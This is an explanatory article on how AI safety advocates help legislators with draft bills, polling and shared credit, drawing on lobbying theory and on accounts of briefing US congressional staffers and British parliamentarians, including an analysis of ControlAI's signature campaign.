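# How AI Safety Advocates Work with Legislators: Draft Bills, Polling and Shared Credit

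## What is the insider approach, and who uses it?

AI safety advocates want governments to reduce the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, either because someone misuses it or because people lose control of it. Some campaign in public, while others try to make themselves useful to the legislators who write the laws.

In the insider approach, an advocate might meet with a state senator and one of his staffers, the employees who do most of a legislator's reading, drafting and meeting. She brings a one-page brief on a single problem, such as AI companies having no duty to report serious accidents. She also brings a draft clause that would create the duty and a poll showing that most of the state's voters favour it. She asks the senator to take the lead by introducing the clause as his own bill, changing whatever he dislikes in it, and answering reporters' questions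 himself. She doesn't ask him to join her campaign or endorse her organisation.

The draft means less work for the senator's staff. Model legislation is text that people outside a legislature write for legislators to adopt or adapt, and it can range from one clause to a whole regulatory regime. The poll gives the senator evidence of how voters might react, which he can use to judge whether the bill is safe to support and then to reassure nervous colleagues. The advocate also gives up credit by keeping her organisation in the background, which leaves the senator more to claim. Credit claiming is political scientists' term for a politician's effort to persuade voters that he personally brought about something they like. She may also want a Democrat and a Republican to share the credit, so that neither party sees the bill as belonging to the other.

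The insider approach seeks influence by helping officials directly, usually in private, with information, drafts and advice. The outsider approach seeks influence through public pressure, such as campaigns, protests, press work and mass letters. A recent example is the seven-figure campaign that the group Irreplaceable launched at the start of December 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The group wants to halt all development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation, so insiders and outsiders can pursue the same goal by different methods.

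### How a bill moves

In American legislatures, only a member can introduce a bill. That member is the bill's author and carries it through the legislature, and other members who sign on are cosponsors. The FRONTIER Act, which would require audits of AI developers, is a typical case. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other cosponsors.

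California recognises a role for outside sponsors, which are organisations that propose a bill, help write it and lobby for it. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced in *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025) that it was sponsoring a 2025 bill on children and AI companions, whose author was Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In Congress, "sponsor" means the member who introduces the bill, but an outside sponsor in California has no vote.

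After a bill is introduced, it goes to a committee, a small group of members responsible for a subject. Most bills stop there. Two companion bills of September 2026 would ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that they went to the Senate's commerce committee and the House's oversight committee, and neither has become law. The majority party picks each committee's chair, and the committee can rewrite a bill ("mark it up") or let it die. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, committee staffers therefore often have more direct sway over a text than staffers in a member's personal office, who juggle many subjects at once.

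An advocate can also offer an amendment, a change to the text of a bill already under way, instead of proposing a new bill. In Congress this is often more likely to succeed. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, as 80,000 Hours notes, so most policy changes have to be added to a bill that Congress can't avoid passing, such as the annual defence authorisation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes members of both parties trying to add limits on chip exports to China in this way.

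Advocates court both parties largely because of the number of votes a bill needs. It usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because a smaller majority can't end a filibuster, the practice of prolonging debate to block a vote. If the president vetoes the bill, overriding the veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the November 2026 midterms, by the count in Lau and colleagues. Even if every one of them backed the same AI bill, it would need four Republican senators to pass, and eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans to override a veto. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, so an AI bill may well need enough votes to override a veto.

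Lau and colleagues report that House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, with more than two dozen members, and that it plans to help write and advance AI bills. That makes the caucus an obvious place for advocates to bring a draft bill.

State legislatures follow much the same steps, with a governor in the president's place. According to 80,000 Hours, they often move faster because a single party dominates many of them. Their staffs are also smaller and have less technical expertise, which presumably makes outside help more valuable. In Britain's Westminster system, the government is drawn from Parliament and controls most of the Commons timetable, so an ordinary member's own bill seldom becomes law. Members instead mainly use debates, questions and amendments to press ministers to act.

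### Preemption

Anyone who works on state laws in the United States has to worry about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. According to 80,000 Hours, the House passed a budget bill in May 2025 that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order is weaker than a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main attempts over the past year to override state AI laws has been a statute.

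For an advocate defending a state law, the preemption clause could matter more than everything else in a federal bill. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan has since proposed what Broadband Breakfast calls "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress has not decided whether to preempt the states at all.

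### Three kinds of meeting

Advocates who get meetings with legislators behave very differently in them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), sorts these meetings into three kinds.

He calls one approach the bazooka. The advocate arrives with talking points, assumes that this meeting is her only chance, and delivers her message regardless of what the official needs that day. The useful assistant listens first. She finds out what the official is working on this month, which may have little to do with catastrophic risk, and then sends a short note on a question that puzzles him or introduces him to someone he should know. Often what he most welcomes is reassurance that he can safely back a measure because another official document already uses the same language. If this goes well for some weeks or months, the official begins to call her. By then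 she is a trusted advisor, and he gives her views on catastrophic risk a proper hearing.

Segerie started with the blunt "bazooka" approach and later switched to the "useful assistant" approach, mostly because of the number of people involved. A parliament has hundreds of members, so an advocate whose blunt meeting goes badly loses only one of them. In the executive branch of a country like France, he reckons, perhaps three or four people matter for AI policy, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can end the advocate's access to all of them. He accepts that the bazooka is therefore more reasonable in a legislature than in a ministry. He also warns that an assistant who never raises the risks she actually believes in becomes a sycophant.

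This is one practitioner's account of what has worked for him in Paris and in international bodies, and he says he has no experience in the United States. The categories are still useful because they separate how an advocate behaves from what she asks for. An advocate can make a modest request as a bazooka or a radical one as a trusted advisor.

Segerie also warns that people tend to conflate, without noticing, the distinctions between insider and outsider, private and public, and executive and legislative work, and he admits to doing so himself. The three usually coincide, but not always. When the campaign group ControlAI briefs a British member of Parliament, it is doing insider work that concerns the legislature and is fairly visible. The European Union's AI Office sits inside an institution but does part of its work in public. CeSIA is nearer the private and executive end, and Segerie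 estimates that about 70% of its work consists of memos and letters to a single policymaker.

### The organisations

Few of the groups that do this work are pure cases. They sort roughly by where they put most of their effort.

Several concentrate on Congress.

- The Center for AI Policy promoted model legislation for a licensing regime, along with smaller proposals, in direct meetings with congressional staffers. It closed in 2025 when its funding ran out.
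- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies on a broad range of AI issues, from present harms to national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* presents it as a bipartisan body that former congressman Brad Carson and the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend founded in late 2023. It remains active: the Senate's lobbying register has a July 2026 update to the entry for Americans for Responsible Innovation.
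- The AI Policy Institute supplies polling. The AI Policy Institute works with polling firms to survey American voters on AI and on particular policy proposals, and also does policy research. Its founder, Daniel Colson, separately founded and runs the AI Policy Network, which does the lobbying.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund approaches Congress from the side of national security. In 2025 its main subject was the security of advanced chips.

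Two have made their names mainly in the states.

- Encode began as a grassroots youth organisation. It now builds coalitions that Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview about the group, describes as running from "family-first conservatives" to Hollywood actors. Encode says that it helped to pass an Illinois law of 2026 on audits of frontier AI companies, and its staff attended the signing.
- The Secure AI Project develops AI safety bills and lobbies for them in state legislatures. In 2025 it was an outside sponsor of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and it worked with the authors of New York's RAISE Act.

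The others are harder to place.

- ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence and has a strategy it calls the Direct Institutional Plan. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison with eight other British campaigns, breaks the plan into two parts: designing concrete policies, and directly informing every relevant person in the democratic process. The briefings are insider work. But ControlAI (2026) also reports more than 160,000 messages from constituents to American and British lawmakers, and mass letters are a standard outsider method.
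- CeSIA works mostly on the French executive and on international bodies, as a deliberate choice. Segerie thinks that in France a well-briefed cabinet advisor is worth far more than a well-briefed member of parliament.
- PauseAI is the nearest of these to a protest movement. It campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI through local groups, though its American branch lobbies in Washington as well. Its British branch had funding only to the end of June 2026 when *One year of PauseAI UK* appeared.

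Few people do this work, and they move between jobs within it. Encode's head of state policy, Nathan Calvin, previously worked at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to the Berkman Klein Center's speaker profile, *Nathan Calvin*.

Some of these organisations come in pairs because of American tax law. Donors to a 501(c)(3) organisation, or charity, can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but the law strictly limits the charity's lobbying and election-related work. A 501(c)(4) organisation, or "social welfare" group, can spend much more of its time lobbying for particular bills, but its donors get no deduction. Many groups run one of each, as 80,000 Hours points out. According to the Center for Responsible Innovation's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy*, the charitable partner of Americans for Responsible Innovation does research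 and educates policymakers, while the advocacy body argues for specific legislative proposals.

A charity can explain to a staffer how AI audits work, or publish a poll about them, with little legal difficulty. Asking a legislator to vote for a specific bill counts as lobbying, and the advocacy body does most of this work. Lobbying is also harder to fund, because many foundations and donor-advised funds can't give to a 501(c)(4).

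## Why would a legislator accept an advocate's help?

Legislators have to act on many subjects, now including AI, that nobody in their office has time to study. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted about 15 people in the average House member's office, with 8.4 in Washington and the rest in the member's district. Awan, in *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, reports that legislative staff made up about 21% of the House workforce in 2025, barely more than interns and temporary staff at 19%. That works out to three or four legislative staff per office to cover every subject.

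An office can't easily solve this by hiring. Since 1975 each House member has been limited to 18 permanent staff, and Kornberg and Whitehead (2026), in *Eight Solutions to Unstick Congress*, note that the usual budget of about $1.5 million rarely covers competitive pay for that many. Committees have more specialists, but House committee staff fell from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023, by Petersen's count.

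Staff also leave often. LegiStorm (2026), a company that tracks congressional employment, gave House offices an average turnover index of 0.72 for 2025, compared with 0.29 for the Senate. The index divides the annual salaries of everyone who left by the salaries the office actually paid, so it gives more weight to higher-paid staff and isn't the share of people who left. The year was also unusual because a new president drew Republicans from Congress into the executive branch. Older figures from the Congressional Research Service suggest more stability, with the median time in post unchanged for 13 job titles in House offices between 2006 and 2016.

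Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote some 750 reports in 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. A science team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, took on part of that work in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff keep coming to him saying "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further instructions.

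The Center for AI Policy estimated how much time a legislative staffer has for a single AI safety proposal. It assumed a hard-working staffer with 3,000 hours a year and six policy areas, which leaves 500 hours for an area such as technology. Dividing those hours among 20 topics gives AI 25 hours, or one hour per proposal if 25 are in circulation. After allowing for interruptions, the group put the figure at 20 to 30 minutes a year. One of its former employees later gave the same figure for AI as a whole, but the calculation gives AI 25 hours before interruptions. All the inputs are guesses, and a real staffer probably spends no time on most proposals and days on the one her boss is about to introduce.

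State legislators have smaller staffs and many AI bills to read. Transformer counted 1,346 AI bills introduced across 48 state legislatures in 2026. State legislatures also lose experience. LegiStorm counted 257 state legislators who left office in 2025 and early 2026, when there were few state elections. In Britain, much of the new technical hiring has been in the executive. The government exempted its AI Security Institute from the usual civil service pay limits so that it could compete for experts, and the technology department brings in people from industry on year-long secondments. This probably helps ministers more than the backbench members of Parliament who have to question them.

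Legislators may be shorter of time than of information. Brookings' *From staff cuts to lagging technology, Congress has a capacity problem* discusses a survey of 184 senior congressional aides from about 2017. Some 62% were dissatisfied with the time and resources members had to consider policy, but only 19% were dissatisfied with their access to non-partisan expertise. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* suggested that access to expertise had improved further since 2022, though only 138 of the more than 2,700 aides invited took part. Both surveys covered policy in general, and AI may well be harder. Still, an office that is short of time but not expertise has more use for someone who will do some of the work than for another report.

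### Lobbying as a subsidy

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, based a theory of lobbying on this shortage. They start with a legislator who already has several goals and cares about some more than others. Voting takes very little effort, but to achieve any of her goals she also has to write proposals, negotiate, and round up colleagues. Her office never has enough hours for everything she wants to do, whereas a lobbyist can spend all his time on one or two subjects.

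A budget line shows every combination of progress on one issue and progress on everything else that a legislator's office can achieve with its hours. The legislator picks the point on the line that best fits her priorities. Most theories of lobbying assume that the lobbyist tries to change those priorities. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, his free labour is a legislative subsidy that moves the line, so the office can achieve more while the legislator still pursues her own aims.

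The form of the help matters a lot. Suppose, for example, that a senator's staff have 100 hours a month for projects she chooses. Without an advocate's help, they spend 20 hours on AI safety and 80 on everything else.

Now an advocate writes an AI speech and background notes that the senator had already decided to produce. This saves her staff 20 hours, which they don't have to spend on AI. If her priorities haven't changed, she treats the help as increasing her staff's time to 120 hours and again gives a fifth of it, or 24 hours, to AI. The advocate's 20 hours of work have added four hours to his cause, and the other 16 have gone to other issues, such as rural hospitals.

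Suppose he brings a draft bill on incident reporting instead. A draft is no use until someone in the office checks it, adapts it and looks for cosponsors. Say that with the advocate's help, each hour the staff spend on it achieves what used to take two. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant, because the office gets the help only in proportion to the hours it puts in. The senator may keep her staff's hours on AI the same and get twice the result, or she may move staff over from other projects because their time now achieves more on AI.

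| Invented example, hours a month | Staff's own work on AI | Advocate's work | Total work on AI | Work on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Finished speech and notes | 4 | 20 | 24 | 96 |
| Ready draft, staff time unchanged | 20 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Ready draft, senator moves staff to AI (rounded) | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |

On a graph, the speech shifts the whole budget line outward. The draft rotates the line outward around the point where the office does no AI work, because the office gets no help there.

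The paper's appendix gives the general rule. Let A be the legislator's progress on the advocate's issue before any help, O her progress on everything else, and I her total available effort. If an hour of effort produces one unit of progress on either, an extra hour of unconditional help adds A/I to progress on the issue, which is 0.2 in the example. The first hour of matching help adds A/I + σ(O/I), where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily she gives up progress on one aim for progress on another. When σ is 1, as in the table's third row, the advocate gains a full hour's worth of progress for each hour he puts in. The last row assumes σ is 2.

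The advocate can therefore be expected to go to his allies, starting with the keenest. For a senator who spends only five hours a month on AI, the same draft would add five hours instead of 20. For a senator who spends no time on AI, it would add none, because there are no hours to match. An opponent has no use for a draft that would advance what he wants to stop. Among equally keen allies, the advocate should prefer a committee chair, whose staff can get more done with each hour.

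Hall and Deardorff expect an advocate's help mainly to make legislators who already agree work harder. Those legislators should introduce more bills, offer more amendments and press more colleagues for support, while few opponents change sides. Hall and Deardorff also expect that groups with no money or voters to offer will get meetings because they bring useful work, and that legislators will sometimes contact advocates first, which fits what Hammond describes.

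The theory is hard to apply to AI safety, because the issue is new and has few committed allies. A senator who "wants to do something on AI" has barely formed a position, and might back audits of frontier developers or a subsidy for data centres. If she takes up the first draft bill she receives, the advocate who wrote it has partly decided what her aim is, as well as helping her pursue it. Hall and Deardorff assume that the advocate and the legislator want the same thing, and acknowledge that their model leaves out disagreement over which policies would achieve it. An advocate may therefore have more influence over an interested but undecided legislator than their model allows.

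### Favours, persuasion or labour

Two older accounts compete with this one. In the exchange theory, a legislator trades votes for something that helps her win re-election, usually campaign money. Neither side can enforce such a bargain in court, so the theory's defenders have to explain why anyone keeps it. They also have to explain why the price of a vote is so low. Thomas Stratmann studied political action committees, the bodies through which interest groups give to campaigns, during debates on two American farm bills. Hall and Deardorff read his results as showing that farm groups won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 in 1985 and $130 in 1990. Interest groups also give most to legislators who already agree with them, and many think tanks and charities get regular access even though they have no money to give.

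In the persuasion theory, a lobbyist knows something the legislator doesn't, such as what a policy would do or how her voters feel about it, and he tells her in order to change her mind. She can't simply take his word for it, because he has a reason to shade the truth. The theory explains why legislators listen to charities, but it implies that lobbyists should concentrate on undecided legislators, and the studies that Hall and Deardorff review find them spending most of their time with firm allies. David Austen-Smith and John Wright defended the theory by arguing that lobbyists visit allies to counter what the other side has told them, but in their model lobbyists visit only the allies who are wavering. It is also unclear why a legislator who needs only enough information to vote yes or no would want long analyses and draft amendments.

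Hall and Deardorff still expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming, and the result is in doubt. Even then, the lobbyist may leave the persuading to an allied legislator and tell her which colleagues are wavering and why. A researcher who compared lobbyists' visits with votes would miss this influence, because the lobbyist never met the legislator whose vote changed.

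The help that AI safety advocates typically offer fits more than one theory. A draft bill provides labour. A poll is mostly persuasion, since Hall and Deardorff class information about voters' opinions among the things that change what a legislator wants. Letting the politician take the credit is closer to exchange, although no money changes hands.

The theories make different predictions about who gets help and what they do afterwards. If lobbying is exchange, legislators' behaviour should follow what they receive, and groups with nothing to trade should get little. If it is persuasion, it should change stated positions and votes, most of all among the undecided. If it is a subsidy, it should leave votes largely unchanged and raise the output of allies. The fact that lobbyists mostly visit their friends is weak support for the subsidy theory, because Hall and Deardorff designed it to explain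 that pattern. Finding that allies who get more visits also work harder wouldn't prove much either, since a sensible lobbyist picks the hardest workers in the first place. A better test would offer drafts to a random half of the sympathetic offices and compare the bills each half introduced. Field experiments that give legislators research or briefings come close to this, but they supply information more often than labour.

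### Why the draft comes first

An office short of time might use an advocate's draft, but that doesn't explain why the advocate would write it years before anybody asks for it. The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run largely independently. Problems come to officials' attention through accidents, statistics or complaints. Specialists develop and revise proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. Politics changes with elections, public mood and turnover in government.

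A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives a proposal a chance of being adopted. Some windows are predictable, such as the yearly defence authorisation, while others follow a disaster or an election. They tend to close quickly, as attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have dealt with the matter. Officials seldom have time to invent a policy, so they turn to existing proposals that specialists have already debated. The people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs keep their favoured solutions ready and wait for a problem to attach them to.

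Combined with Hall and Deardorff's theory, this suggests that the value of a draft changes sharply over time. In an ordinary month, the senator in the example can spend 20 hours on AI. After a serious accident, she may want a bill within a week, and her staff can't write one, so a draft she ignored a year earlier is suddenly very valuable to her. An advocate who had spent years briefing a member would also have to start again with the successor if that member left, and Brookings (2026) counted 56 House members who were stepping down, the most in over three decades.

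Kingdon's account is much better at explaining a success afterwards than at predicting one. Until a policy window opens, neither an advocate with an unused draft bill nor his funders can easily show that the bill is early rather than unwanted.

### Who can supply the most help

Hall and Deardorff themselves raise the objection that if legislators rely on outsiders for labour, the outsiders with the most labour to give may gain the most. Subsidies let a member do more for her constituents than her own staff could manage, which seems good for democracy. But businesses do far more of the lobbying in Washington than anyone else, so the extra effort goes mainly to causes that can pay for it.

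The form of the help also affects people with no lobbyist. The speech in the example freed 16 hours for the senator's other work, so some of the benefit reached them. The draft in the table's last row took 13 hours away from her other work. She and her staff may never know which project they would otherwise have taken up. She has sold nothing and has only worked harder for something she believes in, yet some of her constituents have lost out. Hall and Deardorff think this may be why voters see corruption where legislators sincerely see none.

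AI companies have far more money to spend on helping legislators than safety groups do. Transformer reports that company briefings fill gaps in Congress's own expertise, and Kornberg and Whitehead argue that thin staffing leaves members open to manipulation by special interests.

The usual reply is that legislators choose whose help to accept. A company can't use its help to make a senator work against her own aims, because she can turn down its draft bill and ask a safety group for another. Hall and Deardorff add that legislators can usually tell what a lobbyist wants, because most groups have publicly committed to a position. They also say that a lobbyist caught lying can lose his career. On this view, each side mostly helps legislators who already agree with it.

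That works best for a legislator who has settled views and can choose among helpers. It protects her less on a technical subject where she has not yet formed views, since she may not notice what a friendly advocate's draft leaves out. It also does nothing for a member whose cause has no organised backers. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, wants Congress to hire more expertise of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, told Transformer that an equivalent today would need closer to $100 million.

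## What happens when advocates brief legislators?

Two advocates have published detailed accounts of briefing legislators whose offices knew little about AI. One went to Washington in 2023, largely on his own initiative. The other has briefed members of the British Parliament for ControlAI since 2024. ControlAI also reports how many of the politicians it meets later support its campaign.

### Congressional staffers in 2023

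In May and June 2023, an advocate who writes as Orpheus had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* is a written dialogue in which hath interviews him about them. Orpheus was working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, on its reply to a federal consultation about AI accountability. The trip was his own idea, and he had done little policy work before. He first consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance. Most thought talking to policymakers was important, but few had spoken to a congressional staffer. One fairly prominent person told him not to go.

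He got his meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who handled technology policy. He mostly met with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director. They had many other priorities and were glad to find someone who would answer basic questions, such as what a large language model is, how it differs from other kinds of AI, and how many companies build frontier AI. After he described his work, they often asked about extinction risk or deepfakes, or how the government could regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

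Orpheus expected some ridicule but met very little. Many staffers found it plausible that AI could threaten global security, and some were already worried. But they seldom concluded that their own office should act, and were content that somebody else was thinking about the problem. He believes he mostly moved AI risk a little higher on their internal lists of AI priorities.

Many of them asked whether he had draft legislation. His consultation reply proposed a licensing regime, under which AI developers would need official permission for certain work. Staffers wanted to see this written up like a short bill, but he had no draft to give them. He says people take advocates more seriously if they bring one, though he doesn't explain why.

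Part of the reason is probably that staffers are short of time, and a problem presented without a draft gives them more work. An advocate who writes a draft also has to decide what the word "licensing" leaves open, such as which models need a licence and who can refuse one. Still, only about 10% of offices told Orpheus they were thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. Many of the staffers who asked for a draft may have been checking how serious he was.

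Orpheus judged his success by whether staffers sent him their own drafts, asked further questions or introduced him to colleagues. He didn't trust compliments, because people in the profession are polite. Two staffers introduced him to members of Congress. By the end he knew of about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill advance, and he thinks finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved. So the meetings worked mainly as a search for allies, as one would expect from Hall and Deardorff's theory.

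If he did it again, he would bring draft legislation and a printed one-page summary from the start, and cut the consultation reply, which ran to more than 20 pages. He would also talk more about losing control of AI, which he had mentioned only as one threat on a long list. He doesn't discuss committees, so it is unclear whether any of the four allies worked for a member with much influence over AI bills.

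### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI began in Britain with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez (2025) says she first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she started writing to others without an introduction, and more of them agreed to a 45-minute briefing than she had expected. She kept writing to those who didn't reply, and some later thanked her for it.

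She found that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". Members of Parliament typically have three to five staffers, many of whom spend most of their time on constituents' problems. Members of the House of Lords often have less help, and some have none.

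García Martínez raises the risk of human extinction from AI by quoting a one-sentence statement from 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Orpheus helped draft the statement. She then hands over the list of signatories, which includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If she asserted the risk on her own authority, the listener would expect her to prove it. With the list in hand, the conversation can then move on to why these people are worried.

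Some parliamentarians answer that chief executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She replies that scientists outside the companies give the same warnings, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in equity by speaking out. She also brings press articles and polling, including a YouGov survey with ControlAI, and points out that drug and aircraft makers have to show their products are safe before selling them.

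Relying on famous names saves a lot of time in a 45-minute meeting. But the listener then takes much of the argument on trust, and a technology company could bring its own list of distinguished scientists who aren't worried. García Martínez sees part of this problem and wants parliamentarians to leave with an explanation they can repeat in their own words, since they will have to tell colleagues and constituents why they signed.

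She ends by asking them to support a written statement. The statement reports the 2023 warning and says that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also calls on Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that the staffers and MPs who first saw this statement said nobody would sign it with the word "extinction" in it. They were wrong, and ControlAI can fairly count that as a discovery. But the statement is easier to sign than the word suggests, because signatories agree that eminent people have warned of extinction, not that the warning is right, and ask the government to do what it has already promised. The statement also leaves out ControlAI's main aim, a ban on superintelligence.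 García Martínez says she and her colleagues turned to the ban in later conversations, as parliamentarians came to understand the issue better.

One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Like the staffers who wanted draft text from Orpheus, the parliamentarian wanted something to act on. García Martínez now suggests next steps earlier in the meeting and tries to ask every parliamentarian which colleague she should see next.

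### What the conversion rate counts

By mid-May 2025 García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three of those she met had signed. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to staffers alone, and more than 100 parliamentarians supported the campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a comparison by lgonza and a co-author, reports that the campaign had 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings by 5 May 2026.

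About 93 of the 125 signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had signed, or about 7%. The other 32 signatories belonged to the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Dividing 125 signatures by 160 meetings gives 78%, but the conversion rate given in the comparison is about 48.5%. That rate covers only politicians who weren't already supporters at the time of the meeting, so it leaves out those who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started. These exclusions make sense because a briefing can't have persuaded someone who had already signed.

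Some of the signatures came from sources other than briefings. If each of 160 meetings had been a first briefing for one politician who hadn't signed, a rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving 47 from elsewhere. Emails from constituents account for only about five to ten in the comparison. Some of the rest probably came through colleagues. García Martínez says that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, those supporters began introducing her to others, and each new signature took less work.

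The conversion rate doesn't measure how the rest of Parliament would respond, because it covers only members who agreed to a meeting. If ControlAI emailed 100 members, 20 agreed to meet and ten of those signed, the conversion rate would be 50%, but only 10% of those emailed would have signed. The 80 who ignored the email would probably be busier, less interested or more sceptical, so briefing them too would presumably lower the rate.

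Selection may also explain part of the rise from one in three to almost one in two. If both figures counted people the same way, about 60% of those briefed after mid-May 2025 must have signed. García Martínez may have become better at briefing, and a list of respected colleagues would have made signing feel safer. But more of the later meetings came through introductions, so more of those people may have been partly persuaded already. Some people she briefed in the first months may also have signed much later.

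Members who signed after a briefing did not necessarily sign because of it. Some might have signed if ControlAI had only sent them the text, as others did. To find out, ControlAI could send the statement to a group of members, offer a random half of them a briefing as well, and compare how many signed in each half. Members who turned the briefing down would still count in the half that was offered it.

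### Eight other British campaigns

The comparison measures ControlAI's record against those of eight other campaigns and concludes that ControlAI's campaign is among the fastest and cheapest of its kind in recent British politics. About three full-time advisers did the parliamentary work, out of a staff of 9 to 15. The two authors disclose a potential conflict of interest. Both belong to the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They published it for open criticism partly because of this potential conflict.

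They chose the eight campaigns for variety in method, size and political setting, and all are well known and fairly successful. Leaving out obscure failures makes the test harder for ControlAI. But the variety makes the counts hard to compare. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, a Palestinian solidarity campaign collected them from local councillors, and the charity Results UK counts members of parliamentary groups. Three of the campaigns allow a closer comparison.

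| Campaign | Parliamentarians who signed | Time | What they supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, of whom about 46 were MPs | 16 months | A statement on superintelligence and binding regulation |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | The Climate and Nature Bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | A referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | A parliamentary motion for a climate law |

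ControlAI gathered signatures faster than Zero Hour, the campaign most like it in form. Among MPs alone, however, the People's Pledge gathered about seven signatures a month to ControlAI's three. The People's Pledge had large advantages, including a wealthy chairman with party connections, a friendly press and a public that already favoured a referendum.

The 16 months given for ControlAI may also be too short. The comparison counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings and requests for signatures began in September 2024. Counting from then gives about 20 months, which lowers ControlAI's speed by about a fifth.

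The paper rates ControlAI's request as a "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. Its example of a high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation, which could damage a politician's career. Zero Hour's supporters did back a specific bill, but ControlAI's statement names no bill and leaves signatories free to oppose any particular rule, so "moderate" would fit better.

A better argument is that the subject was new. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had reportedly signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. The early British signatories risked looking foolish in a way that supporters of another climate bill didn't.

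The Big Ask is a more demanding benchmark because it won something new. Friends of the Earth launched the campaign in 2005 to seek a binding national climate law, which no country then had. Eighteen months later a climate bill appeared in the Queen's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, and it became law in November 2008. With three advisers, ControlAI could hardly have matched a campaign that had more than 100 allied organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs. But the Big Ask gives a sense of what a successful parliamentary campaign can achieve in a few years, and it makes the paper's funding conclusion look premature. That conclusion, that ControlAI is one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, rests on signatures that had not yet changed any law.

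### From signatures to legislation

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates in which members raised the danger of superintelligence, one of them on an international moratorium. Peers also asked ministers whether the government would consider a ban. ControlAI counts the debates among its results, and several of its staff attended one by invitation. García Martínez acknowledges that deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development also drew parliamentarians to the subject.

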